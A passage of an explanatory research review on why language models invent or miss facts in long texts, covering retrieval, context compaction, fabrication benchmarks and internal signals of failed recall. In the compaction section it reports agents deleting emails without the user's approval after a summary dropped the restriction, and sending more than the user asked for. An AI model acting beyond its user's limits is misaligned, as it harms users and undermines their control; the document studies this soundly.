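All three sources can act at once, because each part of the network adds to the scores the model uses to choose its next token. Suppose the answer so far reads "The notice period is". The table uses made-up scores and covers only four possible next tokens.

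| Next token | Fit with the sentence | Training | Breach clause | Notice clause | Probability with recall | Probability without recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "90" | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 94% | 10% |
| "30" | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5% | 73% |
| "60" | 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 16% |
| "not" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | under 1% | 1% |

Without the five points from the notice clause, "30" becomes the most likely token, since both training and the breach clause raise its score. If the breach clause is deleted too, "30" is still the most likely at 49%, while "60" rises to 30% and "not" reaches only 2%. With these scores, removing the misleading clause changes which wrong figure is likely to appear but hardly makes the model more likely to abstain.

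The example also shows why it can be hard to trace an error to one source. A reader who finds "30 days" on page 62 would call the answer a wrong extraction, although training contributed more to it than the breach clause did.

### Invented details that come back

Once the model has written "The notice period is 60 days", that sentence is part of the context. If the manager then asks for the latest date to give notice, the retrieval heads can copy from the clause on page 100 or from the model's own answer, which is recent and worded much like the question. If they copy the "60" from that answer, they are accurately retrieving a false detail.

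*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often wrong references return in a conversation. The researchers asked models research questions and required a citation for every factual claim. Another model wrote two follow-up questions based on the conversation. The researchers counted how many of the wrong references in the first answer reappeared in later answers.

| Model | Wrong references in the first answer | Repeated later | Share repeated |
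|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

The seven models repeated 137 of their 1,860 wrong references, or about 7%. GPT-5.2 repeated the largest share but made fewer wrong references than most of the others. A model can therefore be more accurate at first and still be more likely to repeat its errors.

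Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes. That is plausible, but the models had no documents or web search, so the references originally came from training. A model might produce the same wrong reference twice because its training made that reference likely both times, or because a follow-up question mentioned it. The shares are therefore an upper limit on how often a model copied a wrong reference from its own earlier answer, but they do not count new claims that rest on an earlier mistake without repeating the reference.

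The overall share of unsupported claims rose from turn to turn in conversations about law, research and medicine, but the share of answers with invented software or functions fell in conversations about programming. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to the programming questions, which tended to move from a broad request to a narrow problem, leaving less room for invention.

### When a summary replaces the history

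An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file editor. Its history can outgrow the context window. Most agent software then asks a model to summarise the work so far and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. If the summary leaves out a fact, that fact is no longer in the context. For example, if a summary of the supply contract includes only the customer's right to leave on 90 days' notice, the model can't answer a later question about the anniversary from the context, however good its recall. It has to go back to the contract or abstain.

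In *LANTERN* (2026), a test on 94 conversations, only 63.1% of 1,894 facts were still recoverable after a summary had replaced most of the first half. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that exact numbers and exceptions to general rules are lost first, because summaries favour broad patterns. Wording can also become more certain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that when models paraphrased medical texts repeatedly, a growing share of the results sounded more certain than the original. The test used paraphrases, but repeated summarising could turn "probably 60 days" into "60 days" in the same way.

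Compaction is especially likely to lose restrictions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until the user said so. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the restriction. Across their wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such restrictions on average. Longer histories made this worse. In one set of agent histories, the better summarisers kept about 90% of restrictions at 10,000 tokens, but the share fell as the histories grew towards 100,000, because the summaries stayed about the same length and had to leave out more.

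A summary can also add false details. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent looking for a publication about sideshow performers. The agent had identified an 18-inch performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary named Jeffrey Hudson instead, and the agent then searched for the wrong man. Hudson was a real court dwarf in seventeenth-century England, so the name may well have come from training. About 90% of the failures that Chen and colleagues traced to summaries were omissions, and the rest involved invented or altered content.

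Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, checked 26,881 summary entries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote while working through tasks in simulated apps. At most 17.9% of the entries had no support in what the agent's tools had returned or in the previous summary. The share was 3.4% for exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, but 67.7% for tasks still to do. The model mostly copied specific values faithfully and invented what to do with them. In one case, a user wanted to send a friend only the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary recorded the next step as sending the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found.

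Of 35 failed runs, 29 failed on an action that carried out a specific summary entry, and 25 of those entries were unsupported or contradicted by what the tools had returned. Min and Chen traced failures back to something the summary contained, which will tend to miss failures caused by something it left out, so their result may not conflict with the finding that omissions cause most failures. The film example is arguably both an invention and an omission, since the invented instruction had lost a condition. Deleting unsupported entries raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%, which is better evidence than the tracing that these entries did harm.

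Most unsupported entries did not last. Among entries about decisions and pending tasks, only 20.5% of the unsupported ones reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. But each new summary contained about four unsupported entries, because the model kept inventing new ones. An invention can cause harm even if it doesn't last long. In the web searches that Chen and colleagues studied, 97% of summary errors first affected the agent's behaviour in its next step.

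Compaction does not always lower performance. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) varied how early agents had to summarise their work on long programming and research tasks. The timing made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the agents' ability to reopen their files and recover what the summary had left out. Rules that existed only in the conversation were more easily lost. In one set of tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two.

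Access to the original may not be enough, though. On one benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when it had to summarise early. When the researchers also saved its full history to a file and told it where the file was, the score fell to about 0.24. The benchmark covered only three research papers with two runs each, so this further drop may be due to chance. But the file did not restore what the model had lost, perhaps because an agent has to suspect that something is missing before it looks for it.

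## How often models invent details as the text grows

Masking a model's retrieval heads shows how it can come to invent a detail, but not how often an undamaged model does so or whether longer texts make it more common. The two studies that test this most directly disagree. In March 2026, Roig found that most models invented more answers as the text grew. In July, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reported no invented answers at any length up to 512,000 tokens. Both studies asked for facts that were absent from the text and concerned made-up people and places, so no model could have learned the answers in training.

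### Rising rates in open models

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, describes how templates turn the database of made-up facts into commercial leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The same agent can appear in all three, as in a real company's files. The database also serves as the answer key, so nobody has to mark the answers by hand.

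Some absent-fact questions ask about a person or company that the documents never mention. The name looks plausible because it comes from an unused part of the database's list of names, and the right answer is "Unknown" or an equivalent. Others ask for an item that one document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause, and the right answer is "N/A" or an equivalent.

For the March study, Roig tested 35 models with downloadable weights at 32,000 tokens, 26 of them at 128,000, and 11 at 200,000. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. For some of the models, the table gives the lowest fabrication rate at any temperature and on any of the hardware used.

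| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | not tested |
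| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate at the two shorter lengths. The median model invented an answer to about a quarter of the questions even at 32,000 tokens. People who use these models would probably see higher rates, since they rarely know which temperature suits a model best. A temperature of zero, the common advice for factual work, gave less fabrication in 42 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, while a higher temperature gave less in the other 48.

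Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose in 19 of the 26 models and fell in seven, and the median change was a rise of about four percentage points. Several of the models whose rates fell were weak ones that also lost accuracy, but GLM 4.7, whose rate also fell, was among the better models at both lengths. The paper says that fabrication "rises steeply with context length, nearly tripling at 128K", but the tripling refers only to GLM 4.5.

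The evidence is stronger at 200,000 tokens. All 11 models tested at that length had higher fabrication rates than at 32,000, and five had risen by more than 13 percentage points. None was below 10%, but only two of the seven models that had been below 10% at 32,000 tokens were in this group, and one of those, Qwen3 Next, was just a quarter of a point above 10%. GLM 4.5 wasn't tested at 200,000 tokens because its context window is too short.

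### How far to trust the rise

Small changes in fabrication rates between lengths may be due to the questions. The published percentages imply about 126 absent-fact questions at 32,000 tokens and 180 at 128,000. Each length has its own documents and questions, which are the same for every model, so a slightly harder set at one length would raise many models' rates together.

Roig's results show how much the choice of questions can matter. In the 2025 study, Qwen3 Next had a fabrication rate of 40.9% at 32,000 tokens, which Roig attributed to the small number of absent-fact questions, about 11. A repeat with 600 questions gave 19.9%, and the March study gave 7%, both apparently at the same length. The text of the 2025 paper places the repeat at 128,000 tokens, but its list of experiments gives 32,000, and the token totals work out at about 27,500 per question, which fits only the shorter length.

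The 2025 study also tested 11 models at all three lengths, and in seven of them the rate was lower at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000. This is weak evidence against a rise because the test had only 11 relevant questions at 32,000 tokens. It had about 30 at 128,000 and 55 at 200,000, and between those two lengths the rate rose in nine of the 11 models. Together, the two studies support a rise at 200,000 tokens, but the typical rise at 128,000 is too small to be sure of.

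GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose from about 7% to about 70% in the March study and from 10.2% to 78.6% in the earlier one. The two studies used different questions, so the rise is not a matter of sampling. Roig counts any response to an absent-fact question as fabrication unless it is an accepted form of "Unknown" or "N/A", so the rate includes irrelevant or broken text. GLM 4.6 was also failing in other ways at 200,000 tokens, where its best score on questions that a single document could answer was 58%, down from 95% at 32,000 tokens. Endless repetition affected less than 5% of its responses, so it explains little of the 70%. But the paper does not report how many of the remaining errors were names or figures that a reader might have believed.

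### Finding facts and not inventing them

Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air were about equally good at finding facts, so a needle test would rate them about the same. At 32,000 tokens, Llama answered 90.2% of the single-document questions correctly and GLM 91.5%. But when the fact was absent, Llama invented an answer 49.5% of the time and GLM 3.4%.

Finding facts and avoiding fabrication are somewhat related skills. At the settings that gave each model its best overall accuracy, all seven models with fabrication rates below 10% were among the 14 that answered more than 91% of the single-document questions correctly. The other seven of those 14 had fabrication rates between 12% and 29%, so being good at finding facts did not guarantee a low fabrication rate.

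Model size does not reliably predict fabrication either. The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had lowest fabrication rates of 40%, 49.5% and 26.5% at 32,000 tokens. Roig argues that resistance to fabrication comes from training and is shared within model families, and gives GLM as an example of a resistant family. Training is a plausible cause, but the study compares finished models and does not vary their training. GLM 4.7 also does not fit the family pattern well, since its lowest rate at 32,000 tokens was 16%.

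Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a company that sells AI software to businesses. The study covers no closed models, so its figures don't show how often Claude, Gemini or the GPT models would have invented answers to the same questions.

### No fabrication, but many refusals

Eliav tested three closed models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two open Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The text was the "Book of Veyra", a catalogue of 8,780 fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures that a program generated from tables of syllables and numbers. Eliav cut it to six nominal lengths between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens and presented the same facts as headed lists, plain lines, prose and tables. Sonnet and Gemini were tested at all six lengths, and the other three models only up to 128,000 tokens.

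At each length, the models answered 20 questions of each of three types, and they answered each question three times in every format. Recall questions asked for a fact stated in the text, such as the name of a system's star. False-premise questions gave a wrong value and asked for confirmation, as in "The star of Flasb is 500 thousand kilometers wide. Is that right?" when the text gives 412 thousand. Absent-fact questions asked for something the text never states about the entity.

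The models never gave a specific answer in 5,760 responses to absent-fact questions. Those responses covered only about 120 different questions, repeated across formats, runs and models, so they are strong evidence about those questions but much weaker evidence about others.

The models also rarely accepted a false premise. The highest rate for any combination of model, length and format was 8.3%. What increased was refusal to answer:

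| Model | 2,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 0% | 12.5% | 36.2% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% | – | – |

Eliav describes a sharp rise in all five models as they approach the longest text they can handle. The two Claude models fit that description best, reaching 90% and 79%. Gemini refused less often at 512,000 tokens than at 256,000, and Qwen 35B never went above 16%.

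Failures of recall don't fully explain these refusals. At 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly in every format, yet Haiku refused 70% of the false-premise questions. Sonnet refused 15% of them even in a text of only 2,000 tokens, about five pages. The facts needed to correct the premise were in the text, and the models could evidently find facts of that kind. Perhaps they treated claims that the text contradicts as claims it doesn't address. Whatever the reason, the refusal rate partly measures how models handle false-premise questions.

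### Why the results differ

The two studies disagree even on fairly short texts, so length can't explain the disagreement. At 32,000 tokens, the median model in the March study invented answers to about a quarter of the questions about facts absent from the text. The models Eliav tested invented none at 16,000 or 64,000 tokens.

Newer training may account for part of the difference. Roig ran the experiments around Christmas 2025, and most of Eliav's models seem to be more recent. Eliav suggests that developers now penalise confident wrong answers in training, which would make models more likely to abstain, and proposes checking this by comparing a model before and after that stage of training. But Claude Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, before Roig's experiments. Whether a model is open or closed doesn't explain the difference either, since the two Qwen models are open and also invented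 nothing. Qwen3 32B, an earlier model of similar size, had a best rate of 21% in the March study. A fall from 21% to zero within a model family in about half a year is possible but would be remarkably large.

The prompts probably matter more. Neither Roig nor Eliav prints the full prompts, but both papers contain clues. In the 2025 version of Roig's test, questions came with instructions such as "Reply with only the number". A model that follows this instruction literally has no way to say that a lease has no pet deposit. In Eliav's test, many of Sonnet's refusals on recall questions consisted of the words "insufficient information". A model choosing its own words would probably vary its wording, so the prompt may well have offered that phrase. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili found that explicitly instructing a model to admit when the text lacks the answer can reduce invention, but also leads to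 more refusals.

Another difference between the questions could explain why length matters in one test and not in the other. In the Book of Veyra, all solar systems share the same set of attributes, as do all guilds. If a question asks for something the text never states about one system, probably no other system has a value for it either, so adding more systems doesn't add plausible wrong answers. In the lease test, however, one lease may lack a pet deposit while others have one. The 2025 version grew from 10 leases at 32,000 tokens to 60 at 200,000, so a longer text contained more real pet deposits that a model could report by mistake. This explanation is a conjecture, because Eliav does not include an example of an absent-fact question, but it fits the evidence that competing passages do more harm than neutral filler.

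*ClinTraceBench* (2026), a test built from patients' medical records, gives some support to this idea. It asked four models 1,500 questions about facts that the records do not state, so the right answer was always "insufficient information". The table shows how often they gave some other answer.

| Model | No record | Last visit only | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 64.5% | 11.7% | 29.9% |
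| GPT-4o-mini | 31.5% | 10.5% | 30.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 100% | 0.6% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 79.6% | 7.4% | 25.3% |

Every model invented more with the full record than with the last visit alone. Earlier visits make the text longer but also add values that could pass for the missing one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of similar values. The models invented most with no record to read (first column), although for GPT-4o-mini the difference from the full record was tiny. Invention therefore doesn't simply increase with the amount of text. Relevant text seems to make models more likely to report that something is missing, until it also contains enough similar material to mislead them.

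Even with a record to read, Haiku and Sonnet invented answers to absent-fact questions in up to a quarter of cases here, though they never did in Eliav's test. These results also count against the idea that Claude models have stopped inventing such answers.

Nearness to the limit of the context window may also set off failures. GLM 4.6 collapsed and invented details at about the longest text it nominally supports, while Haiku refused most often at the longest text that Eliav judged would fit. Something else must determine whether a model invents or refuses. But GLM 4.5 did fairly well near its limit, inventing details only 3.19% of the time at 128,000 tokens, the longest text that suited its window.

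The scoring rules widen the gap too. Roig's rules would probably count a pet deposit of "0" as a fabrication when the lease has no pet clause, unless the answer key accepts zero as an equivalent, though many readers would find that answer harmless. Eliav's rules err in the other direction by counting every refusal as correct, even from a model that refuses everything. Eliav acknowledges that the zero fabrication rate alone cannot distinguish a model that checked the text from one that declined by reflex.

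At the longest lengths, models may avoid inventing answers largely because they decline questions by reflex. That can't be the main reason at 64,000 tokens and below, because the same models that answered none of the absent-fact questions answered nearly all of the recall questions. They could tell the two apart, at least when the missing item was of a kind that may have been easy to recognise.

The prompts and the questions therefore look like the main causes of the disagreement, and newer training may be a third. To test this directly, researchers could give Eliav's models Roig's leases twice, once with an instruction to reply only with a number and once with "insufficient information" as a permitted answer. If the models invented pet deposits only when told to reply with a number, the prompt would explain most of the gap. If they invented them both times, the competing leases would be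 the more likely cause.

### Facts that are present but missed

Neither fabrication rate measures how often a model invents an answer when the fact is in the text but the model fails to recall it. Little in the text will match a question about a company that appears nowhere in it, but when a model misses the notice clause in the supply contract, the text still contains the right parties, the word "notice" and several periods in days, which make a specific answer more likely. A model could therefore be very good at rejecting unknown companies and still report the wrong notice period.

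The share of all questions that get an unsupported specific answer depends on both situations:

$$P(\text{unsupported answer}) = q\,(1-r)\,g + (1-q)\,f$$

Here $q$ is the share of questions whose answer is in the text, $r$ is the probability that the model recalls such an answer, $g$ is the share of failed recalls in which it gives a specific answer instead of abstaining, and $f$ is the fabrication rate. Questions whose answer is not in the text measure only $f$.

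Suppose that a contract answers 90% of a manager's questions, and that the model still answers half the time when it fails to recall a fact. Suppose also that its fabrication rate, the share of unanswerable questions for which it invents an answer, is 5% at every length. If the model recalls 98% of the facts in a short text, it will give unsupported answers to 1.4% of all questions. If it recalls only 70% in a long text, that share rises to 14%. The increase comes from missed facts, since the fabrication rate has not changed. Invented details can therefore become more common as a text grows even if the fabrication rate stays constant or is always zero.

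Eliav's results include one small measurement of $g$. With the text formatted as headed lists at 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 66.7% of the recall questions correctly and got 20 of 60 wrong. Eliav reports that three in four of the wrong answers were "insufficient information". The other five or so were wrong values, or about 8% of all recall answers. The same model's fabrication rate on absent facts was zero. At 64,000 tokens and below, at most about 2% of recall answers were wrong in any way.

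Five answers are too few for a reliable rate, and the paper does not say whether they were inventions or real values belonging to other entities. But they do show that $g$ can be well above zero when $f$ is not. In about 15 of the 60 answers in the same cell, failed recall instead led the model to deny having information that was in the text. Sonnet scored better at this length with plain lines (86.7%) and tables (81.7%), and Eliav attributes part of that advantage to fewer refusals rather than better recall.

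Other estimates of $g$ come from different conditions. When Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari deleted the evidence for an answer, Qwen2.5-7B gave a confident wrong answer in 63% of cases, but the prompt had not mentioned abstaining and the evidence was missing altogether. In Chroma's tests, the Claude models tended to abstain and the GPT models tended to answer wrongly. So $g$ evidently varies greatly with the model and the prompt, which is one more reason not to infer it from a fabrication rate.

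Roig's studies could supply a much larger sample. At 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B got about 18% of the single-document questions wrong, but the paper does not separate false claims of "Unknown" from wrong names and figures. Roig has promised to release the raw answers, which would let someone count each kind of error for every model and length.

### Where false statements fall in a long answer

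The length of the model's answer may also matter. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that false statements in summaries of long documents tend to concentrate in the later parts of the summary. In a model's thirty-entry summary of the supply contract, the last ten entries would then be more likely to be wrong than the first ten, so a manager with time to check only some of them should start at the end.

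One explanation is that errors build up as an answer grows, because each new sentence can draw on earlier mistakes. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) questions whether length is the real cause. It studied models that describe images. These models also tend to invent details late in a description. The invented details appeared earlier when the researchers cropped each image to about a third of its area. The same happened in another experiment, when they added two sentences describing the image to the prompt and asked the model to describe other details.

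A model may start with what it can see clearly and invent details when it runs out. Cropping leaves it less to describe, and the added sentences use up the obvious details, so it would run out sooner. The same could happen when someone asks for thirty entries about a contract that has only twenty terms worth listing. A shorter summary would then contain fewer inventions because the model would have less space to fill, even if it recalled the contract no better. But contracts differ from images, and a summary could also go wrong at the end because the model has lost track of which clauses it has already covered.

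## Whether the model registers that recall has failed

When nothing in the supply contract matches a question well, retrieval heads tend to rest on the first token, so a failed recall can leave a mark inside the model. The mark prevents a wrong answer only if it affects the decision and outweighs whatever favours a figure. There are therefore three possibilities when a model misses the notice clause and invents a period:

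- no trace: nothing in the model's internal state distinguishes the failed recall from a successful one;
- an unused trace: the internal state differs, but the difference has no effect on whether the model answers;
- an outweighed trace: the difference makes abstention more likely, but not likely enough.

Researchers can look for a trace of failed recall by training a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the failure from the model's internal activations. To find out whether the trace affects the model's answer, they have to change those activations and see whether the answer changes.

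| | Can a probe detect the failure? | Does altering the trace alter the answer? | What does pressure to abstain do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | No | There is nothing to alter | Raises abstention on found and missed facts alike |
| Unused trace | Yes | No | The same, unless training connects the trace to the answer |
| Outweighed trace | Yes | Yes | Raises abstention mostly on missed facts |

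Answering is a choice in a useful sense only if the trace counts against the answer but is outweighed. In the other two cases, the model produces "60 days" the same way it would have produced "90".

Most of the evidence comes from short questions about facts learned in training, so it applies only by analogy to a missed clause in a long contract.

### How recognising a name can suppress a refusal

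When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the model produced both answers. They studied features, which are patterns of internal activity that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as sport or an unfamiliar name. A group of "can't answer" features seemed to be active by default whenever a user asked the assistant something. Michael Jordan's name activated "known answer" features, which suppressed this default, but Michael Batkin's name did not activate them. When the researchers switched on the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

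This arrangement fails when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous co-author of theirs.

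In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features in smaller open models. They counted a film, song, city or basketball player as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to known names such as *12 Angry Men*, and another responded to unknown names such as "20 Angry Men". Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. The unknown-name feature also reduced the attention of heads that pass on what the model has learned about a name, so it seems to affect recall from training as well as refusal.

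These interventions were so strong that they may have had effects the features never have in normal use. Ferrando and colleagues added a change about twice the size of the model's whole internal state at that point, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they needed strengths far above the features' natural activity.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the Gemma features at values that occur naturally. They paired questions about known and unknown names, then copied a feature's value from one question to the other. Suppose a model declines 10% of questions about known names and 50% of questions about unknown ones. If the feature fully explained the difference, copying its value from the unknown-name questions into the known-name questions would raise the rate from 10% to 50%. In the experiment, copying closed only a small fraction of the gap between known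 and unknown names. The same procedure did detect an effect for a direction that controls refusals of instructions, so the method can detect effects.

Familiarity may still influence refusals through other parts of the network. Che and Li also tested a broader measure, the average difference between the model's states for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving a known name an unknown name's value had a strong effect, but the reverse swap had little. In Gemma, the reverse swap had the larger effect. So the models register whether a name is familiar, but it is unclear how much their refusals normally depend on it. Che and Li did not test Claude 3.5 Haiku, so their result doesn't settle the question for that model.

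### Can a document make a name familiar?

In all of these experiments, a known name is one the model learned in training. The customer in the supply contract may be a company that was absent from the training data, but its name may appear 400 times in the contract. This suggests a long-context version of the Karpathy error. By page 200, the model might process the company's name as a known one, which would suppress the default refusal. It would then answer a question about the notice period without having recalled the clause.

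Part of this must be right for any model that declines by default. Models routinely answer questions about companies and people that exist only in a document, so something in the text can suppress the refusal. If it takes the requested fact to do so, the model will still refuse when recall fails, which would fit the rise in refusals near the limit of some models' context windows. If the familiar name is enough, the model may invent an answer when it can't recall the fact.

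Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) examines a related question about public figures by comparing answers about a person's real name with answers about made-up control names when the text doesn't give the requested detail. There the familiarity comes from training, not from repetition. The study also found that two recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, claimed to recognise a specific person in 14% to 20% of the made-up names.

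Existing results on fabrication are mixed. Eliav's absent-fact questions were about entities that the text described, and a familiar name alone was not enough to make those models invent an answer. In ClinTraceBench, models invented more with a patient's full record than with only the last visit, as the hypothesis predicts. But they invented most with no record, when nothing could have made the patient familiar.

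Researchers could test the hypothesis directly with a contract of fixed length that mentions one invented company once and another 400 times. The contract would give no notice period for either company, and no other period in days that a model could report by mistake. If the hypothesis is right, the model will invent a notice period more often for the company mentioned 400 times. The opposite is also possible, since 400 mentions without a notice period are better evidence that none exists. Researchers could also record the known-name features at each mention to see whether repetition activates them.

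### Traces that do not stop the answer

The Polish Bielik models are an unusually clear example of models that register an unfamiliar name internally but show almost no sign of it in their answers. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four of them, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, to identify athletes, cities, writers and musicians in one sentence each. A third of the names were famous, a third were real but obscure, and a third were invented. Before a model wrote anything, the concentration of its internal activity distinguished the famous name from the invented one in 95% to 100% of such pairs.

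The models answered almost every question anyway. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged, although 1,680 were about athletes who were obscure or did not exist. The models seem not to have used the trace, but the prompt asked for a one-sentence answer and did not mention declining, so the trace might have had some effect under another prompt. A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), reports that changing a model's internal activity can suppress abstention as easily as induce it.

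A model can also recognise a name without correctly recalling a fact about it. The largest and smallest Bielik models both recognised the names almost perfectly, but under strict marking the largest gave five correct answers out of five for only 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest did so for none. Among the famous athletes, the concentration of activity separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the model's uncertainty about its first word did. In the contract example, this kind of signal could show that the model recognises the customer's name, but not that it has missed the notice clause.

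Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked for signs of the missing fact itself. Tests of this kind often contrast well-known facts with events after a model's training ended. A probe can then score well just by detecting a recent date in the question. Kazei's 784 questions therefore include 153 about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. (It was Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone else.)

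Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions, all about events after its training cutoff. It declined none of the 296 questions about earlier facts, though it got 156 of them wrong. Nearly all the questions about later events named a year, so the date seems to have triggered the refusals, rather than a failed attempt at recall.

Kazei then trained probes to predict, before the first word of the answer, whether a model that lacked the fact would refuse or confabulate (give a confident wrong answer). The probes were more accurate than the best prediction from the question's text, by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. The margin for Llama 3.2 3B was 2.2 points, which could be noise. In Qwen, the probe seems to have detected mainly how the answer would begin. The ten tokens most closely associated with its prediction of a refusal were all forms of "as", the first word of "As of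 my knowledge cutoff".

To see what this signal controls, Kazei pushed the model's state towards refusal on 30 questions it had answered wrongly. The first word became a typical refusal opening in 97% of cases, but only 30% of the answers ended as refusals. In the others, the model began with a disclaimer and then answered. Pushing the state in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left nearly all correct answers intact. The signal controls how an answer starts but has little influence on whether the model can recall the fact.

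A search through 32,768 features found none that marked confabulation in general. The wrong answers looked like ordinary attempts to answer with the fact missing. The search covered only one layer, and the features captured about half of the variation in the model's state, so a marker could exist elsewhere. But a separate probe that predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B's answer would be correct did at most about three points better than predictions from the question's text alone. For facts it should have learned, Qwen may have almost no internal sign that recall has failed.

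On PopQA, a set of factual questions, a probe for correctness beat the text by 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for the larger Qwen3-4B. Kazei suspects that training explains the difference, because Llama 3's developers taught it to decline questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly. If so, whether a model registers a failed recall depends partly on how its developers trained it.

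Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and needs a cue to decline. Claude 3.5 Haiku does the reverse, declining unless a cue leads it to answer. If neither cue appears when recall fails, Qwen will invent an answer and Claude will decline, even if neither model has a signal specific to the failure. This difference could help explain why Claude models abstained more than GPT models in Chroma's long-text tests, but that is conjecture.

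### Traces that influence the decision and lose

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of outweighed traces in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the questions in the study had no definitive answer. Others came with a passage that lacked the answer, or with several passages from which the researchers had removed one the model needed. The questions with passages are like asking for a notice period that the contract doesn't contain, except that the texts are short.

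They compared the scores of the tokens that could begin a response. If $z_c$ is the highest score of any token that begins an answer and $z_a$ is the highest score of any that begins an abstention, the margin is

$$\Delta = z_c - z_a$$

A positive margin means the model favours answering, and the sign of the margin matched the full response 97.6% of the time. For one unanswerable question, the margin was 3.25, so the best answering token was about 26 times ($e^{3.25}$) as probable as the best abstaining token.

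The margin did reflect whether a question had an answer. On average, it was higher for the answerable question in 81% of random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question. But it was also positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues then worked out what each part of the network contributed to the margin. They traced the decision largely to about 5% of the attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The parts that pushed the model towards answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that pushed it towards abstaining, and the later parts often failed to reverse the margin.

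Amplifying the abstention-favouring parts by up to three times cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, so these parts influence whether the models answer. But it also raised the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. A general reluctance to answer would change both figures in much the same way.

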